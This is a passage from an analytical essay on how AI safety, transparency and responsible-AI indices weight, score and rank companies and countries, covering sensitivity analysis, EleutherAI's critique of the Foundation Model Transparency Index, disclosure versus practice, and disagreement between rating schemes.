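| Information sharing | 16.7% | 18.5% | 0.98 |

Existential safety has a sixth of the weight but accounts for only about 11% of the spread in total scores, because nearly every company does badly on it. Six have an F, and the best have a D+. Governance grades range from F to B, and that domain accounts for almost twice as much of the spread. To raise existential safety's share of the spread to a sixth, the institute would have to increase its weight to about 25% and cut each of the others to 15%. Even then, the ranking of the nine companies wouldn't change, because the bottom six all score 0 in existential safety and the top three are in the same order under any weights.

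Paruolo and colleagues reject the share of the spread as a measure of importance because it can be negative, which makes no sense for a share, and because it assumes a straight-line relationship between a domain and the total. They prefer the correlation ratio, the proportion of the variance in totals that would disappear, on average, if a domain were held fixed. For a straight-line relationship, it equals the squared correlation. By that measure, existential safety looks influential after all, at 0.90, and current harms is the exception.

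The two measures capture different things. Existential safety adds few points to the differences between companies, but it agrees closely with the total because only the top three companies score any points in it. With only nine companies, neither set of figures is a precise estimate.

These figures also don't show where a company should improve. An extra point in existential safety adds a sixth of a point to the total, as it does in any other domain. On the letter scores, Google DeepMind would pass OpenAI if it got a C in existential safety instead of a D. Existential safety's low share of the spread reflects how the companies perform now, and it would rise if a few of them started to do well.

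The same gap between weights and effects appears in better-known indices. The four indicators in the 2009 Human Development Index had weights from 11% to 33%, but Paruolo and colleagues found that all four had about equal influence because they were so strongly correlated. They call weights in such cases "little more than cosmetic". In a 2008 university ranking by the Times Higher Education Supplement, the ratio of teachers to students had 20% of the weight but only about 9% of the total influence. The Sustainable Society Index, which ranks 151 countries, gave equal weight to the sustainable use of resources and to a domain called "sustainable world". Holding resource use fixed would have removed about two-thirds of the variance in total scores, while holding "sustainable world" fixed would have removed about a tenth, because some of the index's domains tend to fall when others rise.

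Makers can't always solve this by choosing better weights. Paruolo and colleagues found that, for most of the indices they studied, achieving the intended influence would require some negative weights, which would mean marking a country down for doing well. Standardising the scores fixes the unequal variances but leaves the correlations, and it makes each score depend on who else is in the index. A company's score could then fall because its rivals improved. That seems too serious a drawback for an index that claims to grade companies against absolute standards.

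### How to test a ranking

For a sensitivity analysis, the OECD suggests varying everything that a reasonable person might dispute, including the indicators, the method for filling gaps, the normalisation, the weights and the aggregation rule, as well as allowing for errors in the data. In practice the work goes like this:

1. List the disputed choices and write down a defensible range for each, before looking at the results.
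2. Draw one option for every choice at random and recalculate the whole ranking. Repeat this several thousand times.
3. Record each company's rank every time, and publish its best and worst rank or the range that contains, say, 90% of the results. This range is a rank interval.
4. Fix one choice at a time and repeat the exercise. The choice that narrows the intervals most is the one that deserves the most argument.

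When only the weights vary and the rule is an arithmetic mean, a small index doesn't need random draws. Suppose that every domain must have between 10% and 30% of the weight. The most extreme cases are then the 15 combinations in which two domains have 30% and the other four have 10%. If one company beats another in all 15, it beats it everywhere in between as well. For the July letters, this gives the following intervals:

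| Company | Published rank | Rank from the letters, equal weights | Rank interval, each domain 10–30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Google DeepMind | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Meta | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Z.ai | 5 | 6 | 6–7 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 6 | 5 | 5–6 |
| xAI | 7 | 7 | 5–8 |
| DeepSeek | 8 | 8 | 7–8 |
| Mistral | 9 | 9 | 9 |

xAI's place is the least certain. It climbs to fifth when risk assessment and safety frameworks each have 30% of the weight, and drops to eighth when current harms and existential safety do. A newspaper could report with some confidence that Meta is fourth on these grades, but it shouldn't make much of the difference between fifth and seventh. This is awkward for the institute's finding that xAI fell from fourth place to seventh. The fall itself is probably real, since xAI's score almost halved, but the exact place it landed on depends on the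 weights.

The xAI case also shows why it's better to vary several choices together. If the weight on either risk assessment or safety frameworks alone rises to 30%, and the other domains share the rest equally, xAI stays behind Alibaba Cloud. xAI moves ahead only when both weights rise, which someone who changed one weight at a time would miss.

Other indices are much less stable. The OECD recalculated its example, the index of technological achievement, with five weighting methods. Finland came first under all five. Norway came fifth of 23 countries when each country got the weights most favourable to itself, twelfth with equal weights, and sixteenth when experts set the weights by comparing the indicators in pairs. South Korea was fifth with equal weights and second with the experts' weights, which favoured exports and university education more.

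An index of countries' AI capacity gives similar results. Campello, Pelegrina and colleagues (2024) tested the Global AI Index in *Mitigating subjectivity and bias in AI development indices*. The index, produced by the news company Tortoise Media, ranked 62 countries on seven dimensions. Moving one percentage point of weight from the operating environment to infrastructure swapped Canada and South Korea, which were fifth and sixth. The researchers also drew the weights at random thousands of times and built a consensus ranking from the results. The United States and China stayed first and second, but the United Kingdom fell from fourth to seventh. The consensus ranking reversed Tortoise's order for about three in ten pairs of countries.

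This does not establish that the United Kingdom belongs in seventh place. Tortoise gave research 26% of the weight and government strategy 4%, while random draws from the same range treat the two as equally important on average, which is also an opinion and arguably a less considered one. Tortoise used unequal weights mainly because it trusted some data more than others, though the OECD warns that this approach favours whatever is easiest to measure.

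Some researchers go further and use the alternative weights to try to produce a better ranking. Athanassoglou (2013) treats each plausible set of weights as a voter and derives a ranking from the votes. Campello and colleagues similarly use contests between pairs of countries, with an extra rule for cases where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. This reduces the influence of any one set of weights, which helps when people can't agree on them. But someone still has to decide which sets are plausible enough to include, and a government that considers research far more important than strategy has no reason to accept a ranking based on an average of randomly generated weights.

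Sensitivity analysis can show that a rank is fragile, but not which weights are right. The 10–30% range in the example is itself a judgement. If the weight on current harms could go up to 50%, both Chinese companies above xAI could overtake Meta, whose interval would widen to 4–6. A maker can choose narrow ranges to make a ranking look solid, which is a good reason to publish the ranges with the results.

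The intervals also cover only the choices the analyst varied. Z.ai's published rank, fifth, lies outside its interval of 6–7 because the calculation varied the weights and started from rounded letter grades. An error in the evidence, such as an impossible benchmark average on a grading sheet, would affect all 15 combinations without widening any interval. The most useful test would probably be to leave out one reviewer at a time and see whether the ranks hold. Only the institute can do this, because it keeps the individual grades confidential.

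## Do the scores measure what companies do or what they disclose?

Even if every rank held when the Future of Life Institute left out one reviewer at a time, the ranking could still measure something other than safety. Recalculating the scores can't establish their construct validity, the degree to which they measure what their name refers to, because every version uses the same evidence. For AI companies, most of that evidence is what they publish or choose to tell the people scoring them, so outsiders can't distinguish a company that runs careful tests in secret from one that runs none.

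An index can address this problem by claiming to measure only disclosure. *Silent Updates* (2026) presents a scorecard of AI companies' disclosures on which a low score means "the absence of publicly verifiable disclosure, not evidence of misconduct". The Foundation Model Transparency Index also has a fairly modest name, since transparency is about disclosure, but even that name is disputed. Critics examined the first edition in detail, and the index team has since rewritten most of the questions.

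### How a company earns a point

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores each company on 100 yes-or-no indicators worth one point each. Of these, 34 concern what goes into a model, such as data and computing power, 30 concern the model and its release, and 36 concern its use afterwards. Every indicator has a definition, notes on what would satisfy it and an example of a good answer. Companies can answer in their own report, and the index team writes one from public sources for important companies that don't. Two team members score each answer separately. In 2025 they agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 answers and settled the other 138 by discussion.

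Each company then sees its provisional scores and has a week to give its first response. On average, companies clarified, corrected or added to their answers on 18.9 indicators and gained 9.71 points. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, gained 19 points.

A company earns most of these points for disclosing information, regardless of what the information shows. Meta estimated that training its model emitted 1,999 tonnes of greenhouse gases, and a figure ten times as high would have counted equally as disclosure. A company can even earn a point by explaining that it doesn't have a figure and naming the supplier that does. A few indicators do depend on conduct, such as whether anyone can download the model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) and whether the company runs a public reward scheme for people who find flaws.

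### EleutherAI's objections

The most detailed criticism comes from EleutherAI, a research group that builds open-source models, in *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency* (2023), by Nathan Lambert, SE Gyges, Stella Biderman and Aviya Skowron. The paper's main example is BLOOM-Z, an openly released model from an international research collaboration, which the index team had scored as a product of the company Hugging Face. The critics acknowledge that they or their institutions took part in that project.

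They mainly argued that the index measured how well a company documents a commercial product. Many of the questions only made sense for a hosted service such as ChatGPT, which a company keeps running, and not for a model, which researchers build once and can release for download. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 48% and got half the points for "Methods" and "Model Basics", although in EleutherAI's view OpenAI had disclosed nothing of substance about its methods. The critics thought researchers would have given it 0. They also objected to counting essays about possible harms as transparency, since a gun company doesn't become more transparent by handing out pamphlets about firearm injuries.

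By EleutherAI's count, more than ten questions didn't apply to BLOOM-Z. One asked what fraction of a model's applications belonged to each market sector, which nobody can know about a freely downloadable model without monitoring its users. BLOOM-Z also lost points for not describing how it handled user data that it didn't collect. The index team replied that it would award those points to any developer that said it didn't store or sell such data. This was a weak reply in 2023, because the team was scoring documents that predated the questions. It became more reasonable in 2024, when companies got the questions in advance and could answer in a sentence.

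EleutherAI also found mistakes. BLOOM-Z lost a point for missing information about who owned the computers used to train it, although that information was in a paper linked from its documentation. After all their corrections, the critics gave BLOOM-Z 85%, while the highest official score that year was 54%. They had an interest in the result, and their total depends partly on which questions they considered unfair and partly on facts the team had missed.

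Later evidence supports the complaint about missed facts. In 2025 the team compared its own searches with those of an AI agent for the six companies that hadn't submitted reports. The agent found relevant information that the team had missed on an average of 13 indicators per company, while the team found information the agent had missed on 8. Not all of this information would have changed a score, but the comparison suggests that a team of experts can overlook something on about one indicator in eight.

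The dispute about open models was over how many points the index gave for openness. EleutherAI calculated that releasing the weights earned one point and giving access to the training data earned two, so what it considered the two most fundamental questions were worth 3 points out of 100. (An earlier version of its critique had missed the point for weights and was corrected.) The index team replied that developers who release weights score on six indicators, including a change log and a policy for retiring old versions. EleutherAI found that GPT-4 had five of those six points, although OpenAI keeps its weights private. EleutherAI's arithmetic was right, but whether one point is too few depends on who is using the index. A researcher who wants to test a company's claims needs the weights and the data, while a hospital that buys a chatbot service may care more about what happens to its patients'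 messages.

The 2025 edition deals with some of the objections and leaves others alone:

| Objection in 2023 | Rule in 2025 | Does it meet the objection? |
|---|---|---|
| Small firms that rent computers can't know their energy use | A firm gets the point if it says so and names the supplier | Yes |
| The team overlooks research papers | Its searches cover papers, code repositories and model documentation | Yes, though searches still miss things |
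| Nobody reports how much scores change after companies object | The team publishes the average and the largest gain | Mostly |
| Companies can score with empty documentation | "Text generation" no longer counts as a description of what a model can do | Partly |
| Paired questions count one topic twice | The team merged some, but still scores a risk test and its reproducibility separately | Partly |
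| Questions don't fit research projects | The team scores only companies | It avoids the objection |
| Weights and training data count for too little | Open weights earn one point and outside access to the data earns another | No |
| Tools for detecting AI-written text don't work, so asking about them invites false claims | The question about detection remains | No |

Leaving out non-profit and academic developers is defensible, but it isn't the only solution. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for Germany's public sector, includes a rating of 39 models on 21 questions about the documentation that the EU's AI Act calls for. Apertus 70B, from the research initiative Swiss AI, came first with 38 points out of 42. Its developers designed it with the Act in mind, which must have helped, but the result shows that a research model can do well when the questions apply to it.

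Wan and colleagues now describe their index as a measure of "the transparency of AI companies", though its title still refers to models. This is close to what EleutherAI said the index had always measured. They also answer critics who see open weights as central to transparency by arguing that a company can let people download a model without telling them much about how it was made. The five companies with open-weight models average 50 points and the eight others 35, but IBM and AI21 Labs account for most of the difference. The other three open-weight companies, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, average only 30.

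### Why 37, 58 and 41 don't form a trend

| | October 2023 | May 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies scored | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Indicators | Original 100 | Same 100 | Revised 100, with 9 unchanged |
| Who wrote the reports | Index team | Companies | 7 companies, and the index team for 6 |
| Average score | 37 | 58 | 41 |
| Highest score | 54 | 85 | 95 |

The average score for 2025 is 40.69. Wan and colleagues report it as 40 in their summary, while Stanford CRFM uses 41 on its website. In one passage of the paper, Anthropic scores 43 and Meta 28, but they score 46 and 31 in the rest of it. With the lower scores, the average would be 40.23, so the 40 may be left over from an earlier draft.

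*The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* used the same questions as six months earlier but collected the answers differently. In 2023 the researchers looked for the information themselves, while in 2024 they asked companies to supply it. The companies made new information public on 16.6 indicators on average. Several, for instance, stated for the first time that they used no human labour to create training data. The higher scores reflect a real gain in public information, but they don't show that the companies had become more open by nature in half a year, because the 2024 scores measured what companies would say when asked rather than what researchers could find.

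In 2025 the questions changed too. Of the 100 indicators, 9 stayed the same, 36 were adapted from old ones and 55 were new. Some of the adapted indicators were deliberately stricter, so a company could lose points by giving the same answer as before.

The set of companies also changed. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI joined with an average of 21.5 points, and the five companies that left must have averaged more than 60 the year before. For the nine companies in both editions, the average fell by only 5 or 6 points, about a third of the headline drop. Mistral, which fell from 55 to 18, accounts for about 4 of those points. Seven of the nine scored lower. Amazon lost just 2 points and Google 6, while IBM gained 31.

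The claim that transparency is back at its 2023 level has the same weakness. The six companies in all three editions average about 7 points higher than in 2023. AI21 Labs rose from 25 to 66, while Meta fell from 54 to 31.

Wan and colleagues acknowledge that the questions, companies, reporting methods and models all differ between editions. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI gave its announcement a blunter headline, *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), and Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026) reported the drop from 58 to 40 without mentioning the new questions. Exame did warn its readers about the new questions. Its article, dated 13 October 2026, still treats the 2025 edition as the latest, and there was no sign of a 2026 edition by then. Citations to Wan and colleagues from 2026 refer to the journal version of the 2025 paper.

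### What companies stopped disclosing

Individual answers are better evidence of a decline. In 2024 AI21 Labs reported that training its model took 6 × 10²³ calculations and between 570,000 and 760,000 kilowatt-hours of energy, and it estimated the carbon emissions. In 2025 it reported none of these figures for its newer model. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its supplier of computing power in 2024 but not in 2025. Meta previously said it trained on 16,000 chips of a particular type. For Llama 4 it gave the chip type and total computing hours but not the number of chips, and it didn't publish a technical report.

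The companies mostly didn't retract what they had published about older models, but they released new models and said less about them, which still leaves users of the new models with less information. Mistral's case is different because the index team scored an open-weight model in 2024 and a closed one, Mistral Medium 3, in 2025. Its lost point for open weights reflects a change in what it was selling as well as in what it disclosed.

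Companies can sometimes disclose less detail without losing points. AI21 Labs once listed 768 chips of one type and 2,048 of another. It now says it used about 1,500 chips and gives a rough split between two manufacturers, but its score for that answer stayed the same.

### How to link two editions

An index team can compare two editions by counting only the points that companies in both earned on unchanged indicators. Exam writers repeat some questions each year for a similar reason. With nine companies and nine indicators, there are 81 answers for each year. If 50 of them had earned a point in 2024 and 44 in 2025 (these numbers are invented), disclosure on the unchanged indicators would have fallen by about 7 percentage points, and neither the new indicators nor the new companies could have caused the drop.

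Wan and colleagues examined progress and regress in the disclosures by comparing what companies had written in different years for the nine unchanged indicators, but they didn't calculate a linked score.

The linked score would rest on nine indicators, which can't represent a hundred, and losing a single answer would move a company's score by 11 percentage points. The same people should rescore both years' answers together, preferably without knowing which year each came from, in case their standards have changed. Since the team wrote the 2025 reports for Anthropic and Mistral, it would be sensible to show the result with and without those two companies.

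A more thorough method is to score the same companies on both the old and the new lists for one year. The team would have to plan this in advance, because companies' 2025 reports cover only the new questions. It would mean extra work for people who already spent a year on the 2025 edition, but without it they can't tell how much of a 17-point fall came from changing the list.

### Do companies score higher because they write their own reports?

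The seven companies that wrote their own reports in 2025 average 54 points, and the six whose reports the team wrote average 25. Wan and colleagues give two explanations. A company can release facts that outsiders couldn't have found, and companies that refuse to take part may also be more secretive in general.

The first explanation clearly accounts for some of the gap. On 59% of the indicators about data, computing and other inputs, only companies that had written their own reports scored a point. The figure was 17% for indicators about the model and 22% for those about its use. An outsider can read a company's terms of use but probably can't find out how it divides its computing power among its teams. Companies also gained an average of 9.71 points on the same questions during the response period, which lasted only a few weeks, and this shows that effort raises scores.

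To test the second explanation, the team looked at six indicators where the evidence has to be public anyway, such as open weights and documentation for responsible use. Companies that wrote their own reports averaged 4.6 out of 6, and the others 3.5. Every company had two of the six, a change log and terms of use, which narrows the gap in percentage terms. On the other four, the averages are about 2.6 and 1.5, or 64% and 38%, a gap nearly as wide as the one in total scores. Extra work on a report can't explain this gap, so general openness seems to matter too, although four indicators and 13 companies are thin evidence.

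Companies chose whether to write a report, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. Only 7 of the 23 companies the team contacted agreed to write one (30%, compared with 74% in 2024), and all seven had taken part before. Three of them, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, pull the average up. They sell mainly to businesses, which want to know what they are buying. The other four average 36.5, less than the 46 scored by Anthropic, which didn't write its own report but spent a lot of time discussing its scores with the team.

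Refusing to take part affects companies differently. xAI wrote no report but still got a score, 14 points, because the team thought it too important to leave out. Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia declined and got no score. The average of 41 therefore covers only companies that volunteered or that the team considered too prominent to omit, and the average for the whole industry could be higher or lower.

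A better test would have the team write and score a report on every company first, then let the companies submit their own. The difference between a company's two scores would show what its participation added. Comparing the companies' first scores would be a fairer way to measure how open they are without being asked.

### Is the AI Safety Index unfair to open models?

Mistral, which came last in the July 2026 AI Safety Index, said the index was designed for closed models and penalises open-weight ones, according to an AFP story on Boursorama, *Mistral dernier d'un classement sur la gestion des risques IA*. The company argued that businesses using its models decide how to adjust and deploy them, and can build safety controls to suit their own situation.

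Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, replied that the institute had contacted Mistral many times and that Mistral, unlike most companies, hadn't even answered the questionnaire. Five of the nine companies had answered it.

Tegmark's reply helps explain why the reviewers had little evidence about Mistral, but it doesn't address the objection that the questions don't suit the company. That objection could be right even if Mistral ignored the questionnaire.

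The objection is partly right for some indicators. One indicator on the grading sheets is protection against retraining that removes a model's safeguards, and Anthropic's entry there records that its leading models stay private. A company that lets people download its weights can't offer that protection. Whether this is a bias depends on what the index is supposed to measure. If people can strip the safeguards from a downloaded model and use it to cause harm, a lower grade reflects a real risk. Mistral's point that customers can add their own controls applies to customers who want controls, not to someone who downloads a model to avoid them.

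Most other indicators have little to do with open weights. A company can test a model for dangerous capabilities before release whether or not it plans to publish the weights, and the test arguably matters more if it does, because published weights can't be recalled. Whistleblowing policies also work the same way in both kinds of company.

Open weights alone can't explain Mistral's last place, because Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek also release open models and all three ranked above it. (An English version of the AFP story, NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, swaps the ranks of DeepSeek and Z.ai.) But all four companies are in the bottom five, which is consistent with the index penalising open models and also with these companies doing less about safety.

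Mistral's results in the transparency index suggest that its failure to disclose information also affects its score. In 2024 Mistral wrote its own report, on an open model, and scored 55 points. In 2025 the index's team wrote the report, on a closed model, and Mistral scored 18, with no points on the 34 indicators covering data, computing and other inputs. The questions also changed, so nobody can say how much each change contributed to the fall. But the index gives a point for open weights, so a penalty for openness can't have been the reason.

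### When is silence evidence that a practice is missing?

If 50 of 100 companies have an emergency plan for a dangerous model and 45 of them publish their plans, 55 companies are silent, and 50 of those (91%) have no plan. If only 10 publish their plans, 90 companies are silent, and 56% of those have no plan. In general, the chance that a silent company lacks a practice is (1 − p) / (1 − pd), where p is the share of companies with the practice and d is the share of those that disclose it, assuming that no company falsely claims to have it. Silence is therefore strong evidence that a company lacks the practice when d is close to 1, but provides almost no evidence when d is close to 0.

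The value of d varies widely between indicators. All 13 companies in the transparency index publish a change log, so a company that didn't would stand out. None adequately discloses how far its training data overlaps with the tests it uses to advertise its models, so silence on that question doesn't distinguish one company from another.

Disclosure can also change when somebody asks. Sixteen companies had made voluntary commitments to the US government that included protecting their model weights from theft, but 11 of them had published nothing about that protection by the end of 2024. In the 2025 transparency index, 8 of 13 companies described their security measures, some of them for the first time. The two groups of companies aren't the same, and some may have introduced new measures in the meantime. Still, several had probably been protecting their weights all along without saying so,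 and an index that treated their silence as negligence would have been wrong about them.

For some indicators, the inference makes no sense. Every model costs money to train, but only IBM (about $10 million) and Writer disclosed how much. Copyright lawsuits make companies wary of describing their training data, and Google told the index team that figures on computing power could help competitors work out its methods. A zero on these questions is fair evidence that a company is secretive, but not that it is careless.

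Some practices only work if people know about them. A promise not to sue outside researchers who test a model in good faith doesn't protect anyone if the company keeps it private, and outsiders can't use a secret procedure for reporting flaws. An index can therefore count these practices as absent when a company doesn't disclose them.

Internal tests for dangerous capabilities matter most for a safety index, and they are also where it is hardest to tell what companies do from what they disclose. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their models can do, but only 4 evaluated risks before release and reported the results at the time. Good capability results attract customers, whereas risk results may help someone sue, so a company that publishes no risk results may have done no tests or may have kept the results to itself. If the grade is meant to show a buyer or an official how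 much assurance they have, a lower grade seems reasonable in both cases, because neither company has given them anything to check. But it would be misleading as a comparison of how much care the companies took.

Disclosure can also earn companies too much credit. Eight companies list the safeguards they added after training, but only three publish evidence of how well those safeguards work. If an index gives a point for the list alone, a company can earn it without showing that its safeguards work. Similarly, of the 12 companies that publish capability tests, only 2 release the code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat them.

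Index makers could reduce both kinds of error by recording why an answer is missing. Anthropic said that the information for 27 of the 100 indicators was proprietary. Google acknowledged that it didn't disclose the answer to 30 and gave specific reasons for some. The total score treats a refusal with a reason the same as a blank, although a buyer could challenge the reason or ask for the information under a confidentiality agreement.

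## Why do different indices disagree about the same company or country?

Two groups can read the same company's documents and give it very different scores. The best evidence on why this happens comes from ratings of corporate sustainability, which investors have used for decades. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six agencies that rate companies on environmental, social and governance performance. For the 924 companies that all six covered in 2014, the correlation between two agencies' ratings averaged 0.54 and ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 across pairs of agencies.

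### Scope, measurement and weight

The six agencies used 709 indicators between them. Berg and his co-authors sorted these into 64 categories and divided the disagreement into scope, measurement and weight. Agencies differ in scope when, for example, one covers lobbying and another ignores it. They differ in measurement when both cover labour practices but one looks at staff turnover and the other at court cases. They differ in weight when they disagree about how much a category should count.

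Suppose two agencies rate Aster, the fictional AI company:

| Category | Agency A | Agency B | Gap in points | Source of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testing | 80, weight 50% | 50, weight 50% | 40 − 25 = 15 | Measurement |
| Incident reporting | 40, weight 50% | 40, weight 30% | 20 − 12 = 8 | Weight |
| Lobbying | Not covered | 20, weight 20% | 0 − 4 = −4 | Scope |
| Total | 60 | 41 | 19 | |

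Rating agencies usually differ in both the score they give a category and the weight they assign to it. To separate the two effects, the researchers estimated the weights that best reproduced each agency's published ratings, then compared the agencies' scores under a common set of weights.

Measurement accounted for 56% of the disagreement, scope for 38% and weight for only 6%, so the agencies would have disagreed almost as much if they had all used the same weights. They measured even some simple facts differently. Their scores for whether a company had separate people as chief executive and chair had an average correlation of just 0.59.

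The researchers also found that an agency that scored a company well in one category tended to score it well in others, beyond what the other agencies' scores would predict. This may be because analysts specialise in companies rather than topics, so their general impression of a company affects every score they give it. The AI Safety Index could have the same problem, since its reviewers can grade one company in several domains. Its domain scores are strongly correlated, which could be due to this effect or to careful companies tending to be careful about everything.

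These percentages may not apply to AI indices. Scope probably matters more for them, because some cover a single document and others cover everything from benchmarks to lobbying, while sustainability agencies all try to cover roughly the whole of a company's conduct. Outsiders can't do the full calculation for the AI Safety Index without the reviewers' confidential weights and grades, but they can often work out which kind of difference explains a particular disagreement.

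### How SaferAI scores a company

SaferAI scores little besides safety frameworks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, applied 65 weighted criteria to the frameworks of twelve companies. They based the criteria on a proposal that adapts risk management from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each company and criterion, they published a score, quotations from the framework, their reasoning and a suggested improvement. A company that disagrees with its score can therefore point to the exact line it disputes, which is impossible with the AI Safety Index's grades.

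| Dimension | What a framework should explain | Median score | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | How the company finds known and unknown risks | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | How much risk it accepts, and which test results trigger safeguards | 17% | 28% |
| Risk treatment | How it prevents theft and misuse, and how it checks that this works | 21% | 54% |
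| Risk governance | Who makes decisions and who checks them | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | | 18% | 51% |

The last column shows the score of an imaginary company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion. That company would score only 28% for risk analysis, because none of the twelve clearly says how much risk it is willing to accept, and all of them score below 25% on that criterion. The gap between the median and the best is much wider in governance, where companies can copy what other industries already do. For example, only Anthropic documents a position similar to an executive risk officer, and seven of the twelve score zero on internal audit.

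Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere, a Canadian developer, scored lowest, at 8%. The scores are low partly because the standard comes from industries that have had decades to develop their methods.

The researchers acknowledge that a company may not follow its written commitments. They also acknowledge that they assess whether commitments are present, not how good they are. A framework is still worth scoring separately from the company's conduct, because California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, and vague promises are hard to enforce.

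### Why Meta came third in one index and last in the other

SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute both published scores in July 2025. They had five companies in common:

| Company | SaferAI | Rank | AI Safety Index | Rank among the five | Squared difference in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 35% | 1 | 2.64 | 1 | 0 |
| OpenAI | 33% | 2 | 2.10 | 2 | 0 |
| Meta | 22% | 3 | 1.06 | 5 | 4 |
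| Google DeepMind | 20% | 4 | 1.76 | 3 | 1 |
| xAI | 18% | 5 | 1.23 | 4 | 1 |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how similar two rankings are. It is 1 when they are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. The formula is 1 − 6D / (n(n² − 1)), where D is the sum of the squared differences in rank and n is the number of companies. Here D is 6 and n is 5, so the correlation is 1 − 36/120 = 0.7.

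That correlation suggests fairly good agreement, but with only five companies it could be due to chance. If one of the rankings were random, 14 of the 120 possible orders would give a correlation of 0.7 or higher. The figure also depends heavily on Meta, since the two indices rank the other four companies in the same order.

The indices probably disagree about Meta mostly because they differ in scope. SaferAI gave Meta credit for what its published framework says, while the institute's panel averaged its grade for the framework with grades for five other domains. The institute's later grades, from July 2026, fit this explanation, since Meta got its best grade, a C-, for safety frameworks and its worst, an F, for existential safety. SaferAI's scores for Meta and Google DeepMind were also only two percentage points apart, so a slightly different reading of a few criteria could have reversed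 their order. Google DeepMind's lead in the AI Safety Index was much more substantial, at 0.70 grade points.

A rank correlation doesn't show whether two indices give similar scores. Both indices rank Anthropic first, but its 35% from SaferAI sounds like a clear fail and its C+ from the institute like a modest pass. SaferAI compares companies with what it thinks a mature high-risk industry would have in writing, while the institute's panel uses its own grading scale.

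Agreement between SaferAI's ratings and the 2026 AI Safety Index would not be independent confirmation, because the Index's panel graded safety frameworks using SaferAI's indicators and evidence. If SaferAI overlooked a commitment in a company's framework, the company could lose points in both assessments. The overlap affects one of the Index's six domains, so the two total scores can still differ considerably.

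The third company index gives another comparison. Seven companies appear in both the transparency index and the AI Safety Index from December 2025:

| Company | AI Safety Index | Transparency index |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 46 |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 35 |
| Google | 2.08 | 41 |
| xAI | 1.17 | 14 |
| Meta | 1.10 | 31 |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 32 |
| Alibaba | 0.98 | 26 |

The safety and transparency rankings of the seven companies have a rank correlation of 0.71, or 0.89 without xAI, which came fourth for safety and last for transparency. One possible reason for xAI's differing ranks is that it answered the Future of Life Institute's survey for that edition of the safety index but wrote no report for the transparency index. The institute therefore had information about xAI's practices that the transparency team lacked, and the difference may reflect which team xAI chose to give information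 to more than how safe or open it is.

The AI Safety Index doesn't include the three highest scorers in the transparency index, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs. Anthropic is fourth in the transparency index, 49 points behind the leader, but someone who read only the AI Safety Index might think it was the most open company in the industry.

### What the Global Index on Responsible AI rewards

Indices of countries differ even more in scope. Adeleke, Adams and colleagues (2026), in *Global Index on Responsible AI*, explain how they score 135 countries and jurisdictions on five equally weighted dimensions:

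- inclusion and diversity
- ethics and sustainability
- labour and skills
- trust and safety
- the government's own use of AI

Within each dimension, 60% of the score comes from AI policy, 10% from the work of civil society groups and 30% from "enabling conditions", such as the rule of law and cybersecurity.

The weights date from the first edition, for which each team member divided 100 points among the parts of the index. Policy gets the most because the team considers government action the main driver of responsible AI. Civil society gets only 10%, partly because its influence on policy is indirect and partly because the data are less complete and harder to compare, which is unrelated to its importance. Adeleke and colleagues hope to raise its weight once they have better data, which could change countries' ranks even if nothing in those countries had changed.

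The team applies its penalty for unacceptable government uses of AI, such as social scoring or discriminatory public services, after averaging the dimensions, so that good policies can't fully make up for abuse. One documented case reduces the total by 4%, two by 7%, three by 9%, and four or more by 10%. A country with 53 points and two cases would drop to 49.3. Even the maximum penalty is fairly mild.

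The penalty also depends on somebody discovering and reporting the abuse, which is harder where the press and civil society are weak. Thirty-five countries received a penalty, and some of the other 100 may have avoided one because nobody could document their governments' abuses.

Policy scores depend partly on how much extra credit binding rules get. Each policy indicator is worth up to 22 points, most of them for the type of document a country has. The highest-scoring types earn 12 points if they are binding and 11 if they aren't, while a guideline earns 7 and a draft 1. But in the main report, Adams and colleagues treat the shortage of binding rules as a central problem. Where countries in the Global South have an active framework on a topic, it is binding in 22% of cases, compared with 58% in the North. Someone who thinks only enforceable rules protect people would give binding law far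 more than one extra point, and might rank the countries quite differently.

One of the enabling conditions is the share of a country's electricity that comes from low-carbon sources. It makes up 3% of the total before any penalty, the same as the country's policies on AI safety and security. Clean power is relevant to AI's environmental impact, but few people who look up a country in a responsible AI index would expect it to count as much as safety policy.

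### The United States, China and the United Kingdom

The table compares the Global Index on Responsible AI with the Global AI Vibrancy Tool, which covers AI activity, and with Tortoise's index of AI capacity. The last column shows how far a country's rank moved when Adeleke and colleagues tried other weights and other ways of putting the indicators on a common scale.

| Country | AI activity, 2023 data, of 36 | AI capacity, 2023, of 62 | Responsible AI, 2026, of 135 | Range for responsible AI |
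|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 | 1 | 27 | 21–33 |
| China | 2 | 2 | 42 | 40–72 |
| United Kingdom | 3 | 4 | 7 | 6–11 |

These results are compatible. The United States can lead the world in AI research and investment while 26 other countries do more to govern AI responsibly. Its exact rank on responsible governance is uncertain, but no combination in that range puts it near first.

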